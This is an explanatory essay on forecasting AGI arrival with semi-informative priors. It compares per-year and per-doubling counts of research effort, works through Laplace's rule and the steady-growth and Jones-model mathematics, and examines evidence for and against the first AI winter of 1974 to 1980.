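# When Doublings of Cumulative AI Research Effort Keep Pace with Calendar Time

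## Two ways to count the research effort spent on AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. It has been a central aim of AI research since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, usually considered the field's founding. One way to forecast when AGI will arrive is to look at what current systems can do and how quickly they improve. A cruder method estimates the probability that AGI will arrive by some future date using only the research effort already spent without producing it and the further effort likely to be spent by that date.

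Such a method needs a unit of research effort, and each additional unit counts as one more chance. The obvious unit is a calendar year of research. Another is a doubling of all the AI research done so far. The two counts can grow at similar rates for decades and then diverge, which makes the forecasts diverge too.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, makes both kinds of forecast and compares them. It imagines a person who goes into isolation in 1956 and each year learns only how much went into AI research and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson estimated that in 2021 this person should assign a probability of about 4% to AGI by the end of 2036 if they count calendar years, or about 8% if they count growth in the total amount of research. Because this person knows nothing about any actual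 AI system, Davidson offers both figures as starting points for people who do, not as all-things-considered forecasts.

### Researcher-years, doublings and trials

A researcher-year is one person doing AI research for one year. The number of people doing AI research in year t is r(t), and the cumulative effort R(t) is the total number of researcher-years up to time t. For example, ten people working for five years add 50 researcher-years to R. A doubling is any period over which R grows to twice its size.

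Suppose a field's cumulative research effort, R, grows from 1,000 to 8,000 researcher-years over twenty years. The first count is twenty calendar years, and the second is three doublings of R, from 1,000 to 2,000, then to 4,000, then to 8,000. Each doubling takes as much research as the field has done in its whole history up to that point, so the first takes 1,000 researcher-years and the third takes 4,000. A field that grew only from 1,000 to 2,000 over the same twenty years would also score twenty on the first count, but one on the second.

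In this kind of forecast, a trial is a unit of elapsed effort that the forecaster assumes has a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI. It doesn't have to involve an experiment or any particular attempt. Under the per-year count, every calendar year is a trial, and under the per-doubling count, every doubling of R is a trial. The first field above has therefore had twenty failed trials on the per-year count and three on the per-doubling count.

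Davidson's own research trial is smaller than a doubling. It is a 1% increase in R, and he counts in percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of effort that AGI will take. About 70 such steps make one doubling, since 1.01 multiplied by itself 70 times is very nearly 2. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of producing AGI. The chance of getting through 70 steps without it is 0.999 to the power of 70, or about 93%, which leaves 7% for the doubling as a whole. It makes no difference whether the doubling runs from 1,000 to 2,000 or from a million to two million. A constant chance per step and a constant chance per doubling are therefore the same assumption in different units. (The 7% is also about the right size: Davidson's central inputs give each doubling an initial chance of roughly 6%.)

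If R were zero in 1956, the first researcher-year would be an infinite percentage increase, and percentage counting would make AGI certain immediately. Davidson avoids this by assuming that a small amount of relevant research came before 1956. The per-year count needs no such assumption, only a start date.

### Laplace's rule, and what is wrong with its first guess

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's method, begins with the naive way to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, which is to divide successes by attempts. That gives zero no matter how many attempts have failed, so it can't be right for a technology that people might still invent.

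The classic fix is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed when asking whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p. We start by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then update after each result. If all n trials so far have failed, the rule gives the next one a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

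Failures lower the hermit's estimate of p, but not p itself. Each candidate value of p starts with some weight, and a failed trial multiplies that weight by 1 − p, the probability of failure if that candidate is correct. After 64 failed years, a candidate of 10% a year keeps about a thousandth of its original weight, a candidate of 1% keeps 53%, and a candidate of 0.1% keeps 94%. Once the weights are rescaled to add up to one, the smaller values count for more, so the weighted average, which is the hermit's estimate, falls.

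From 1956 to 2020 there were 64 years without AGI, so Laplace's rule, with each year as a trial, gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year and about a 20% chance in the sixteen years to the end of 2036. Davidson rejects the rule because of the probabilities it gives before any failures have occurred. Someone using it in 1956 would have had to give AGI a 1/2 chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, but ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year probability rises to 99% if each trial is a month and drops to 83% if each trial is two years.

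One reader defended the rule in the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, the forum post that announced the study. The reader pointed out that the Dartmouth participants were wildly optimistic, so an optimistic prior might fairly reflect opinion in 1956. The reader also recalculated the forecast in days instead of years and got nearly the same answer for 2036, about 10% in each case if one rules out AGI before 2028. Finally, the reader argued that people call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because decades of work have failed to produce it, so lowering the prior for that reason and then again for the failures would count the same evidence twice.

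Davidson conceded that the early optimism is a reason for a higher starting probability, though not one as high as 50%, and that hindsight might have made his own range too conservative. I think he had the stronger argument about the choice of unit, at least on the arithmetic, because the unit stops mattering only after so many failures that anyone who believed the rule should have expected AGI long before.

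In his other, neater argument, the hermit of 1956 puts 20% on AGI being impossible and spreads the other 80% according to Laplace's rule. Sixty-four years of failure are very unlikely under that rule but certain if AGI is impossible, so by 2020 the hermit would put more than 90% on impossibility and less than 2% on AGI by 2036. Lowering the chance for the first year from 1/2 to 1/100 raises the forecast for 2036 to 6.3%, because the failures are then far less surprising and impossibility gains much less weight.

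### The formula with one virtual success

Laplace's rule gives the same answers as a simple bookkeeping trick. Before the real trials begin, pretend to have seen two others, one success and one failure, and then take the share of successes among everything seen so far. Davidson keeps the one virtual success and adds more virtual failures. Let the first-trial probability, the chance of success before any failure has come in, be 1/N. That amounts to one virtual success and N − 1 virtual failures. After n real failures, the chance for the next trial is

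1/(N + n).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2.

A forecast to 2036 has to cover several trials, say m of them. The next trial fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If it does, the one after fails with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on up to the last. Multiply these fractions together and each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m) as the chance that all m fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

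m/(N − 1 + n + m).

Davidson's central yearly case has N = 300, n = 64 for the years from 1956 to 2020, and m = 16 for the years to the end of 2036. That gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%. (Epoch AI's guide gives the first-trial probability itself as 4%, which is a slip; it is 1/300, or a third of one per cent.)

The table gives the results of the same calculation for other first-trial probabilities. Its second column shows the chance that a forecaster in 1956, before any failures, would have given to achieving AGI in the first sixteen years of research.

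| First-trial probability | First 16 years, seen from 1956 | Next year, after 64 failures | By 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

The failure to build AGI so far largely determines the result in the top row but hardly affects the bottom one, because somebody who thought from the beginning that AGI would take centuries has learned little from 64 years without it. This matters for the choice between counts because a different unit changes n as well as m, and a change in n affects an optimist's estimate much more than a sceptic's.

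The formula gives the same answer whatever the size of a trial, provided that all three quantities use the same unit. In months, the 299 virtual failures become 3,588, the 64 real ones become 768 and the sixteen years ahead become 192, so the answer is still 4.2%. Converting doublings to 1% steps multiplies all three quantities by 70, so the fraction doesn't change then either. With Laplace's rule the answer depends on the unit, but only because the rule always uses a single virtual failure.

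This partly answers a commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the forum copy of Epoch AI's guide, who denied that a "first trial" is clearly defined or has any sensible probability. The first trial is arbitrary, but N − 1 has a meaning that doesn't depend on it. It is the amount of effort by which the forecaster, before the start, gives AGI even odds of having arrived. A first-trial probability of 1/300 a year is equivalent to a median of 299 years. The commenter's objection has more force on whether anyone has good grounds for choosing 299 years rather than 99 or 999.

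Davidson chose the number by comparing AGI research with other undertakings. He listed eleven large scientific and technological achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years, and argued that a serious field pursuing a feasible goal should be given a fair chance of success within a century. A value of 1/300 makes that chance 25%. Comparison with notable mathematical conjectures suggests about 1/170 a year, and the rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggests a ceiling of 1/130. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and called all of the arguments behind it fairly weak. In the yearly case, varying only this number across that range moves the forecast from 1.5% to 8.9%, a wider spread than the gap between his two central estimates.

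The number of virtual successes matters less. With v of them, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(N + n/v), so a smaller v makes each failure lower the estimate more. If the estimate starts at 1/100 and 100 trials fail, it falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/1100 with a tenth of one, and 1/110 with ten. Davidson thought the drop to 1/1100 far too steep and the drop to 1/110 far too shallow, and preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1. Using 0.5 would lower the central yearly forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%.

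A harder problem is that the formula always makes the first trial the most likely to succeed, which implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson tried a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which lowers the early probabilities. When he held the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed, the forecast for 2036 changed by less than a factor of two. That is reassuring, but switching from counting years to counting research also changes the forecast by a factor of two.

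Counting in doublings does not by itself determine how failures should change the forecast. In an earlier essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Owen Cotton-Barratt also gave every doubling of total resources an equal chance of success, but only within limits. Suppose the solution must take between 1,000 and 1,024,000 researcher-years, a span of ten doublings. Each doubling starts with a 10% chance of success. If the first three fail, success must come in one of the remaining seven, so the chance for the next doubling rises to 14%. In Davidson's formula it would fall, because he sets no upper limit on the research effort required, and without one a long run of failures is a reason to think the task harder. Davidson accepts that a model like Cotton-Barratt's suits a forecaster who is confident that AGI will have arrived by some definite point.

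The per-doubling count uses the same formula as the per-year count but changes what goes into n and m. The field in the earlier example grew from 1,000 to 8,000 researcher-years in twenty years. The next twenty years will add twenty yearly trials however much research is done, but they will add another three doublings only if R reaches 64,000. If the field instead does another 7,000 researcher-years of work, as it did in the previous twenty years, R will reach 15,000, which is less than one doubling. Under what history of growth do the two counts give the same answer?

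## Why steady growth makes the two counts agree: from Price (1963) to Jones (1995)

The per-year and per-doubling counts agree when the number of researchers has long grown at a constant percentage rate and continues to do so. Each doubling of the cumulative effort R then takes the same number of years, so counting doublings is equivalent to counting years in larger units.

A field might do 1,000 researcher-years of work in one decade, 2,000 in the next and 4,000 in the one after that. If the same pattern stretches back indefinitely, the earlier decades contributed 500, 250, 125 and so on, which add up to 1,000. R is therefore 1,000 at the start of the first of these three decades, and it reaches 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 at the end of each successive decade. Each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but it still takes one decade because the field has twice as many people by then.

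### The proof

Let the number of researchers grow at a constant rate g, so that r(t) = r(0)e^(gt). Here g is the continuous rate, the natural logarithm of one plus the annual rate, so growth of 4.3% a year means g = 0.042. Integrating r over all times up to t gives the cumulative effort:

R(t) = r(t)/g.

Under steady growth, cumulative research R is always the same multiple of current research r, so both grow at the rate g. The stock growth rate, h, is r/R, this year's research as a share of all research so far. R grows at the rate h because only current research adds to it, so h = g and R doubles every ln 2/g years. The doubling time is about 16 years if researcher numbers grow by 4.3% a year, 6.6 years at 11% and 3.6 years at 21%.

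Conversely, if equal percentage increases in R, such as doublings, always take equal amounts of time, then R is growing exponentially, and its slope, r, is growing exponentially at the same rate.

For any other history there is a simple rule. The growth rate of a fraction is the growth rate of the top minus the growth rate of the bottom. The top of r/R grows at g and the bottom at h, so h itself grows at the rate g − h:

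dh/dt = h(g − h).

h always moves toward g, rising while it is below g and falling while it is above, even if g changes from year to year. If g stays constant, the ratio R/r approaches 1/g, and the gap between them halves each time the workforce doubles. At 4.3% a year, halving the gap takes 16 years, which is slow compared with how fast a field's funding can change. Davidson likewise says in a note that R grows as fast as r only "in the long run". h stays below g for some time after a boom begins, and above g for some time after a slump begins.

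### Price and the growth of science

Much of the early evidence for steady growth came from Derek de Solla Price, a British physicist who became a historian of science. While teaching in Singapore around 1950, he put volumes of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in chronological order and noticed that the height of the volumes for each year increased exponentially. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he used statistics from many fields to conclude that science as a whole grew exponentially too. He estimated that the number of scientists or publications doubled every 10 to 15 years, which is growth of 4.7% to 7.2% a year.

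Price's most famous figure was that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time. This follows from steady growth. Suppose that people live for 45 years after becoming scientists, and that the number of new scientists doubles every 15 years. Three doublings fit into 45 years, so only one eighth of all scientists entered the profession more than 45 years ago, and the other seven eighths are still alive. Price also gave the figure as seven eighths, or 87.5%. More generally, if scientists live for L years after entering a field that grows at rate g, the share still alive is 1 − e^(−gL).

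Price also made the point about work instead of people. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*, he said that a young scientist who looks back at the end of a normal life span will find that 80 to 90% of all scientific work ever done took place within that lifetime. This claim is about R and follows from the same formula.

The formula doesn't contain a date, so if growth is steady, most of the scientists who had ever lived were alive in 1700, and the same was true in 1800 and 1963. Price saw that steady growth therefore couldn't by itself explain why the science of his day looked so different from that of earlier centuries. The per-doubling count also relies on steady growth, because it agrees with the calendar only if each year's research is always the same share of the total to date.

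Later estimates are close to Price's, though not to each other. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, put the doubling time of the scientific literature at 12 years and repeat the figure of 80 to 90%. Future of Life Institute's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* uses counts of new PhDs and finds a doubling time of about 18 years since 1961. American growth began to level off in 1971, but Chinese growth later made up for it. The early part of the PhD series is weak because data for most countries other than the United States begin only in 1999, and the earlier values come from linear extrapolation. Even so, the gap between 12 and 18 years matters when counting doublings, because over 36 years of steady growth papers would double three times and PhDs only twice.

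Price didn't expect exponential growth to last. Science had grown about tenfold every fifty years for 250 years, and another century at that rate would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". He argued that growth must follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens out. In a passage quoted in The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, he wondered whether the long exponential period had been a kind of adolescence that was already ending. He seems to have been too early, since the PhD figures show growth slowing only a little after 1961.

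The same limit applies to AI research. Davidson started from an estimate of 22,000 AI researchers and calculated that growth of 12.9% a year for another eighty years would produce 360 million, or about 5% of the world's present population. He expected the number to level off by 2100, setting aside the possibility that AI systems would add to the effective number of researchers.

### Jones's model of research

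Steady growth explains why doublings arrive at regular intervals. Davidson's reason for counting doublings at all comes from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

Jones was responding to earlier growth models, whose history Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) recount in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* In those models, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers. A fixed number of researchers can then keep technology growing exponentially forever, and doubling the number doubles the growth rate. Jones pointed out that this didn't fit the American record, in which research effort had increased enormously over the twentieth century while productivity growth had stayed roughly level or fallen.

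In Jones's model, technology improves according to

dA/dt = δrA^φ,

where A is the level of technology, r is the number of researchers and δ is a positive constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, they make new discoveries harder to find. The earlier models correspond to φ = 1. Any φ of 1 or more implies that adding researchers permanently raises the growth rate of A, which is what the American data failed to show, so Jones restricted φ to values below 1.

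To find the level of technology that a given amount of research produces, divide both sides by A^φ and integrate over all past time. The right-hand side becomes δR, because R is the integral of r. The left-hand side becomes A^(1−φ)/(1 − φ), provided that A was negligible in the distant past. Rearranging gives

A = kR^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ) and k = [(1 − φ)δ]^m.

The exponent m here is different from the m in the forecasting formula, which is the number of future trials. Because φ is below 1, both k and m are positive. Multiplying R by any factor multiplies A by that factor to the power m, however large R is. If φ = 0.5, then m = 2, so raising R by 1% raises A by 2.01%, and doubling R quadruples A. If φ = −1, then m = 0.5, and doubling R raises A by 41%.

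The growth rate of A is m times h. When the number of researchers grows steadily, this rate equals the constant mg, so in the model technology improves at an unchanging rate even as the workforce grows rapidly.

The per-doubling count needs one more assumption, that every 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Equal percentage increases in R then also have equal chances. Davidson counts in percentages partly because he is uncertain about orders of magnitude, but he also argues that successive 1% improvements in technology seem to involve similar amounts of qualitative progress. If equal absolute increases in A had equal chances instead, each successive 1% improvement would be more likely than the last to produce AGI, and Davidson's impression is that striking breakthroughs don't become more frequent in this way. This assumption is the weakest part of the derivation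 because, while there is a good deal of data on φ, the link from the level of technology to the chance of AGI rests on a judgment about what progress feels like.

Researchers working at the same time may duplicate each other's work, so economists sometimes replace r in the model with r raised to a power below 1. If r grows at a constant rate, this adjusted effort also grows at a constant but slower rate. The trials stay evenly spaced, and a forecaster who makes the same adjustment to the typical growth rate used for comparison gets the same probabilities as before.

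### How fast other fields have grown

Bloom and colleagues tested whether research becomes less productive as a field grows. They estimated the "effective number" of researchers mainly by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, so that a rise in salaries wouldn't look like a rise in staff. For medical research on particular diseases, where spending figures are hard to separate, they counted publications instead.

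For the United States as a whole, effective research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s, an average of 4.3% a year. The growth it produced per researcher fell by a factor of 41. (Davidson uses the 4.3%, which he dates to 1930–2014, as his typical growth rate.) Individual fields varied widely:

| Field and measure of research | Period | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US research | 1930s to 2014 | 4.3% | 16 years |
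| Computer chips | 1971 to 2014 | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969 to 2009 | 7.8% | 9 years |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969 to 2009 | 4.2% | 17 years |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969 to 2009 | 5.9% | 12 years |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969 to 2009 | 1.3% | 53 years |
| New drugs | 1970 to 2014 | 6.0% | 12 years |
| Cancer, clinical trials only | 1975 to 2006 | 8.5% | 8 years |
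| Cancer, all publications | 1975 to 2006 | 4.0% | 17 years |

The doubling times apply only if each field grew steadily at its average rate, but a field could have the same average after one boom and decades of stagnation. The paired rows show that the growth rate also depends heavily on where one draws the boundary of a field. Cotton research doubled every 12 years or every 53, depending on whether it includes pesticides and herbicides.

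The chip figures are good evidence for φ below 1. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. If φ were 1, an 18-fold increase in research effort should have made that rate 18 times higher, but it hardly changed.

The same data show roughly how much m can vary. In steady growth, m is the growth rate of the technology divided by that of research effort. For chips, m is 35/6.8, or about 5, so φ is about 0.8. Corn seed research grew at 7.8% a year but crop yields grew at only about 1.5%, so m is about 0.2 and φ is far below zero. On these figures, a doubling of cumulative research multiplied chip density by about 35 but raised corn yields by only 14%. For each technology, though, equal percentage increases in cumulative research would have brought equal percentage improvements, so a forecaster who counts doublings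 needs to know only that φ is below 1.

The Asterisk article *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that researchers still produce valuable innovations at historical rates, but markets have become worse at turning them into productivity. If so, economy-wide productivity understates technological progress, and the 41-fold decline partly reflects the change in markets. This is a reasonable objection to the national figures, but it has much less force against the chip figures, which measure the technology directly. It also doesn't change how much research effort has grown.

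### Counting researcher-years one at a time

Steady growth makes research trials keep pace with calendar years only if the forecaster counts proportional increases in cumulative research. Davidson considered and rejected two other ways of counting trials. One treats every researcher-year as a trial. The other treats each calendar year separately and counts 1% increases in the number of researchers working that year, so a year with twice as many researchers contains about 70 more trials.

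The table compares the number of trials per year under these methods for a field that starts with ten researchers and a stock already in steady state, then grows by 11% a year.

| What counts as a trial | At the start | After 32 years | After 64 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A researcher-year | 10 | 282 | 7,956 |
| 1% more researchers within a year | 231 | 567 | 903 |
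| 1% more cumulative effort R | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The forecast depends on how each row changes over time, not on the size of a trial. Only the count of 1% increases in R stays constant and so keeps pace with the calendar. Researcher-years grow exponentially, and the within-year count rises by the same amount each year.

Giving every researcher-year an equal chance of producing AGI can make a forecaster oddly confident about when it will arrive. Suppose that, before research begins, a forecaster gives AGI even odds of arriving within the first million researcher-years. By the formula with one virtual success, the chance of AGI by the time R researcher-years have gone by is R/(R + 1,000,000). This chance reaches 10% at 111,000 researcher-years and 90% at nine million, an 81-fold increase in R. If R grows 11% a year, that increase takes about 42 years. The forecaster, who was supposed to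 have almost no idea how hard AGI is, would be 80% confident that it will arrive within a particular 42-year window. Davidson found a spike of this kind when he plotted the probabilities, and saw no reason why someone so uncertain should favour success after 50 years of research over success after 30 or 70.

The forecast doesn't fall after repeated failure either. Once R is much larger than a million, the chance of success in the coming year is that year's research divided by all research up to the end of it. At 11% growth this is 9.9%, and it would still be 9.9% after a thousand years without AGI. Under the per-doubling count, the chance keeps falling as failures accumulate.

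Jones's model would support counting researcher-years if φ were exactly 1, because each researcher-year would then raise A by the same percentage. The evidence suggests that φ is below 1, in which case the percentages are not equal. The within-year count gives more plausible forecasts, but Davidson could not find a simple connection between it and the model.

His preferred count also has faults. Ten people working for a century add as much to R as a thousand people working for one year, although the ten have far more time to build on each other's results. Like the two methods he rejected, the count doesn't account for the fact that fields often grow because their research is going well. A sudden influx of researchers adds trials, but it may also be evidence that earlier trials achieved something.

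### When the agreement is exact

The two counts give identical probabilities at every date only if the number of researchers grows at a constant rate from the start date to the date of the forecast, the stock is already in steady state at the start, and the first-trial probabilities match. Both counts must also have the same start date and number of virtual successes.

Matching the two counts means choosing a chance of AGI per doubling that agrees with the chance per year at the field's actual growth rate. Davidson's central yearly case gives AGI even odds of arriving within 299 years. At 4.3% growth a doubling takes 16.5 years, so 299 years is 18.2 doublings. The 64 years without AGI up to 2020 become 3.9 doublings, and the 16 years to the end of 2036 become 0.97. The forecast chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 0.97/(18.2 + 3.9 + 0.97), or 4.2%, the same as when counting in years.

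If the field grows just as steadily but at 11% a year, and the even odds stay at 18.2 doublings, the doublings are still evenly spaced, one every 6.6 years. But 9.6 of them now fall before 2021 and 2.4 in the next sixteen years, and the forecast rises to 8%. Even spacing alone therefore doesn't make this forecast equal the yearly one. The two differ because the field is growing faster than the rate at which the forecaster matched the two counts, even though its growth has never changed. At double the matching rate, the first fifty years of research would have a 25% chance of producing AGI, the same as the first hundred years have under the per-year count.

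The two counts continue to agree only if growth stays constant in the future. Davidson considered a case where the number of researchers grows at 4.3% a year until 2100, about 150 years after the field began, and then stays level. Both counts agree up to that point, giving a 67% chance that AGI takes longer than 150 years. But the per-year count gives a 3% chance that it takes longer than 10,000 years, while the per-doubling count gives 51%, because a field of constant size needs more and more years for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

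The condition on the initial stock is easier to overlook. In steady state R equals r/g, so at 4.3% growth a field with ten researchers in 1956 would need to have accumulated about 240 researcher-years of work already. If it had only ten, R would double within the first year and go through 8.4 doublings by 2020 instead of 3.9, even with the same number of researchers each year from 1956 on. Nearly all the extra doublings come early, and the sixteen years after 2020 add about one doubling in either case. The forecast for 2036 drops from 4.2% to 3.7%. For someone who began with a first-trial probability of 1/100 a year, it drops further, from 8.9% to 6.6%, because the additional failures lower an optimistic prior more.

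Davidson assumes that the stock was in steady state in 1956, which he calls a standard assumption in economics. This is natural for an economy with centuries of technological progress behind it, but less so for AI. Even at 11% growth, it implies that by 1956 people had already done almost ten years' worth of AI research at that year's level of effort, though most histories say the field was just beginning.

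## The first decades of AI research, 1956 to 1980, and the disputed first winter

In its first two decades, AI research grew far faster than the 4.3% a year at which Davidson matched the two counts. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the first major history of the field, compared the ten pioneers at the Dartmouth conference of 1956 with the nearly 1,000 people who registered for the 1977 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, December 2023) repeated the comparison. A hundredfold increase over 21 years means continuous growth of 22% a year, or a doubling every 3.2 years.

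The number of doublings again depends heavily on the stock assumed for 1956. With ten researchers that year and steady 22% annual growth, R doubles 9.8 times by 1980 from a stock of ten researcher-years, 7.6 times from the steady-state stock of 46, and 5.5 times from a stock of 200. A stock of ten is probably too low, since the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, describes earlier work, including Claude Shannon's chess papers of 1950 and a conference on automata that he and John McCarthy organised in 1952.

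Neither of McCorduck's figures is a count of researchers, and the first is uncertain. Haigh said in a 2023 talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, that about 20 people attended the Dartmouth workshop, most of them for short periods. Using 20 as the starting figure lowers the growth rate to 19%.

Two endpoints also can't show whether growth was steady in between. About 600 people attended the first IJCAI, in Washington in 1969, according to Nilsson (2009), in *Conferences, Books, and Funding*. Growth would then be 31% a year from ten people to 600 in 1969, but only 6% a year from then until 1977. Some of that slowdown comes from comparing a small summer workshop with a conference sponsored by sixteen technical societies. But the slower years overlap with a period that many accounts describe as the first AI winter.

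### The case for a winter

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding for and interest in AI. The first is usually dated from 1974 to 1980. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, traced it to forecasts that researchers failed to meet. In 1958, for example, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. No such machine existed when the 1970s began, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Defense Department agency that funded most American AI research, started to cut its support. The AI researcher Hans Moravec remembered contracts worth two million dollars a year being "cut to almost nothing", and Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, called it the "end of Eden".

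In Britain, the trouble came from a survey of the field by Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, had asked him to write it. McCarthy wrote in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that the Council wanted help deciding on requests for AI funding. Haigh says more bluntly that it wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI laboratory.

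Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and research that helped explain the brain. He opposed the ambitious research meant to bridge the two, a general science of machine intelligence. His main argument was the "combinatorial explosion": the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast with the size of a problem that methods that work on small problems fail on large ones.

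American researchers first heard of this second-hand. The April issue of the SIGART Newsletter (1973), which went to members of an American interest group on AI, based its account on two magazine articles and private communications, because the Council had not yet released the report. The report came out later that year, with replies from four other scientists including Michie, as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*. In July Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory for BBC television, and that summer's IJCAI at Stanford showed the tape five times. The newsletter's editor thought that Lighthill had lost, but wrote in the October 1973 issue that the more important question was how the Council would now allocate its money.

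Meanwhile, Congress had restricted the military to funding basic research that had a direct military use. The National Research Council dates this restriction to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, while Haigh dates it to a 1973 law. Lighthill's report also prompted the Defense Department to set up its own panel, which raised some of the same doubts, and ARPA (by then called DARPA) moved money out of robotics. The agency had been spending $3 million a year on speech understanding since 1971. It ended that programme after five years and did not go ahead with the five-year follow-up it had planned.

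### Haigh's case against it

Haigh accepted that particular laboratories may have suffered but denied that the field shrank. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the group that published the newsletter. SIGART was part of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American professional society for computer scientists. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew about 17% a year before Lighthill's report and 21% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, or under 5% a year, so the general growth of computing explains little of the rise.

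The evidence that SIGART grew is stronger than the evidence that it grew faster after 1973 than before. The December 1973 issue of the SIGART Newsletter mentions "our 1831 members", nearly 50% more than Haigh's figure for the same year. The number comes from a machine-read scan and may be wrong, or the two figures may cover different months or different kinds of member. If 1,831 is right, membership grew about 24% a year up to the end of 1973 and 14% a year from then until mid-1978. Growth would then have slowed when the winter supposedly began, though membership would still have doubled in less than five years.

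Haigh also suspected that conference attendance and publications would show steady growth, and the IJCAI conferences provide some figures for both. Attendance was about 600 in 1969, about 400 in London in 1971, over 730 at Stanford in 1973 and nearly 1,000 in 1977. IJCAI (1969) lists 63 papers, IJCAI (1971) lists 66, IJCAI (1973) lists 85, IJCAI (1975) lists 148, IJCAI (1977) lists 235 and IJCAI (1979) lists 226. The table gives continuous growth rates before and after 1973.

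| Measure | 1969 to 1973 | After 1973 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGART members, if 1,241 in 1973 | 17% | 21% (to 1978) | 19% |
| SIGART members, if 1,831 in 1973 | 24% | 14% (to 1978) | 19% |
| IJCAI attendance | 5% | 8% (to 1977) | 6% |
| IJCAI papers | 7% | 16% (to 1979) | 13% |

Every row shows growth after 1973, and only the second shows a slowdown. The paper counts are the least reliable because they depend on how many submissions the organisers accepted. In 1973 they received about 150 submissions, roughly the number of papers that appeared in 1975, so the apparent increase between the two conferences could be due entirely to less strict selection. The 1977 list also includes panel discussions. Attendance depends on location, as the dip in London suggests, and there is no figure for 1975, when the conference was held in the Soviet Union.

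Haigh argues that so many people remember a winter, despite signs that the field was growing, because the cuts fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, whose members and graduates were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Contemporaries elsewhere seem not to have noticed a winter. In October 1973, a few months after the Lighthill debate, SIGART's chairman was planning more conferences because the field "continues to grow and proliferate".

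### Members are not researchers

SIGART's membership could nearly triple while AI research barely grew, if most of the new members worked in other fields. Membership cost three dollars a year, or five for people outside the ACM, and included a newsletter. A questionnaire sent with the October 1973 issue asked whether members read the newsletter, and one of the possible answers was "Just Browse". A few years later, the group's own bulletin divided American AI into three parts: a few highly visible sites with major efforts, many sites with fewer workers, and a diffuse set of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them.

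How much this matters depends on how much research the ordinary member did. Suppose that 300 of the 1,241 members in 1973 worked on AI full time and the others gave it a tenth of their time, for a total of 394 researcher-years that year. If the number of full-time researchers stayed at 300 while membership rose to 3,500, the total would reach 620 by 1978, which is growth of 9% a year. The total would stay flat only if the full-time group fell to 49. But if the other members spent only 2% of their time on AI, about a week a year, a fall to 254 would be enough to keep the total flat. The SIGART figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

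What happened at the large laboratories therefore matters, and McCorduck's history gives some support to the other side on this point. She found that MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and SRI (the Stanford Research Institute) dominated the 1977 conference, and that other laboratories made a "sparser" showing than she would have expected in so large a field. If these four institutions still did much of the research, cuts there were more than a local problem.

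The evidence that they lost much money is mixed, however, and falls far short of showing a general collapse. The National Research Council concluded that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much", but the agency began to demand interim reports and more tangible results. SRI did suffer, because it had committed itself heavily to robotics. Nilsson, who had chaired the programme of the 1973 conference, wrote only that support for basic research "grew and then waned a bit". Moravec's memory of contracts that almost disappeared could still be accurate for particular projects. American prices also nearly doubled between 1973 and 1980, so a budget that stayed level in dollars would have paid for fewer people.

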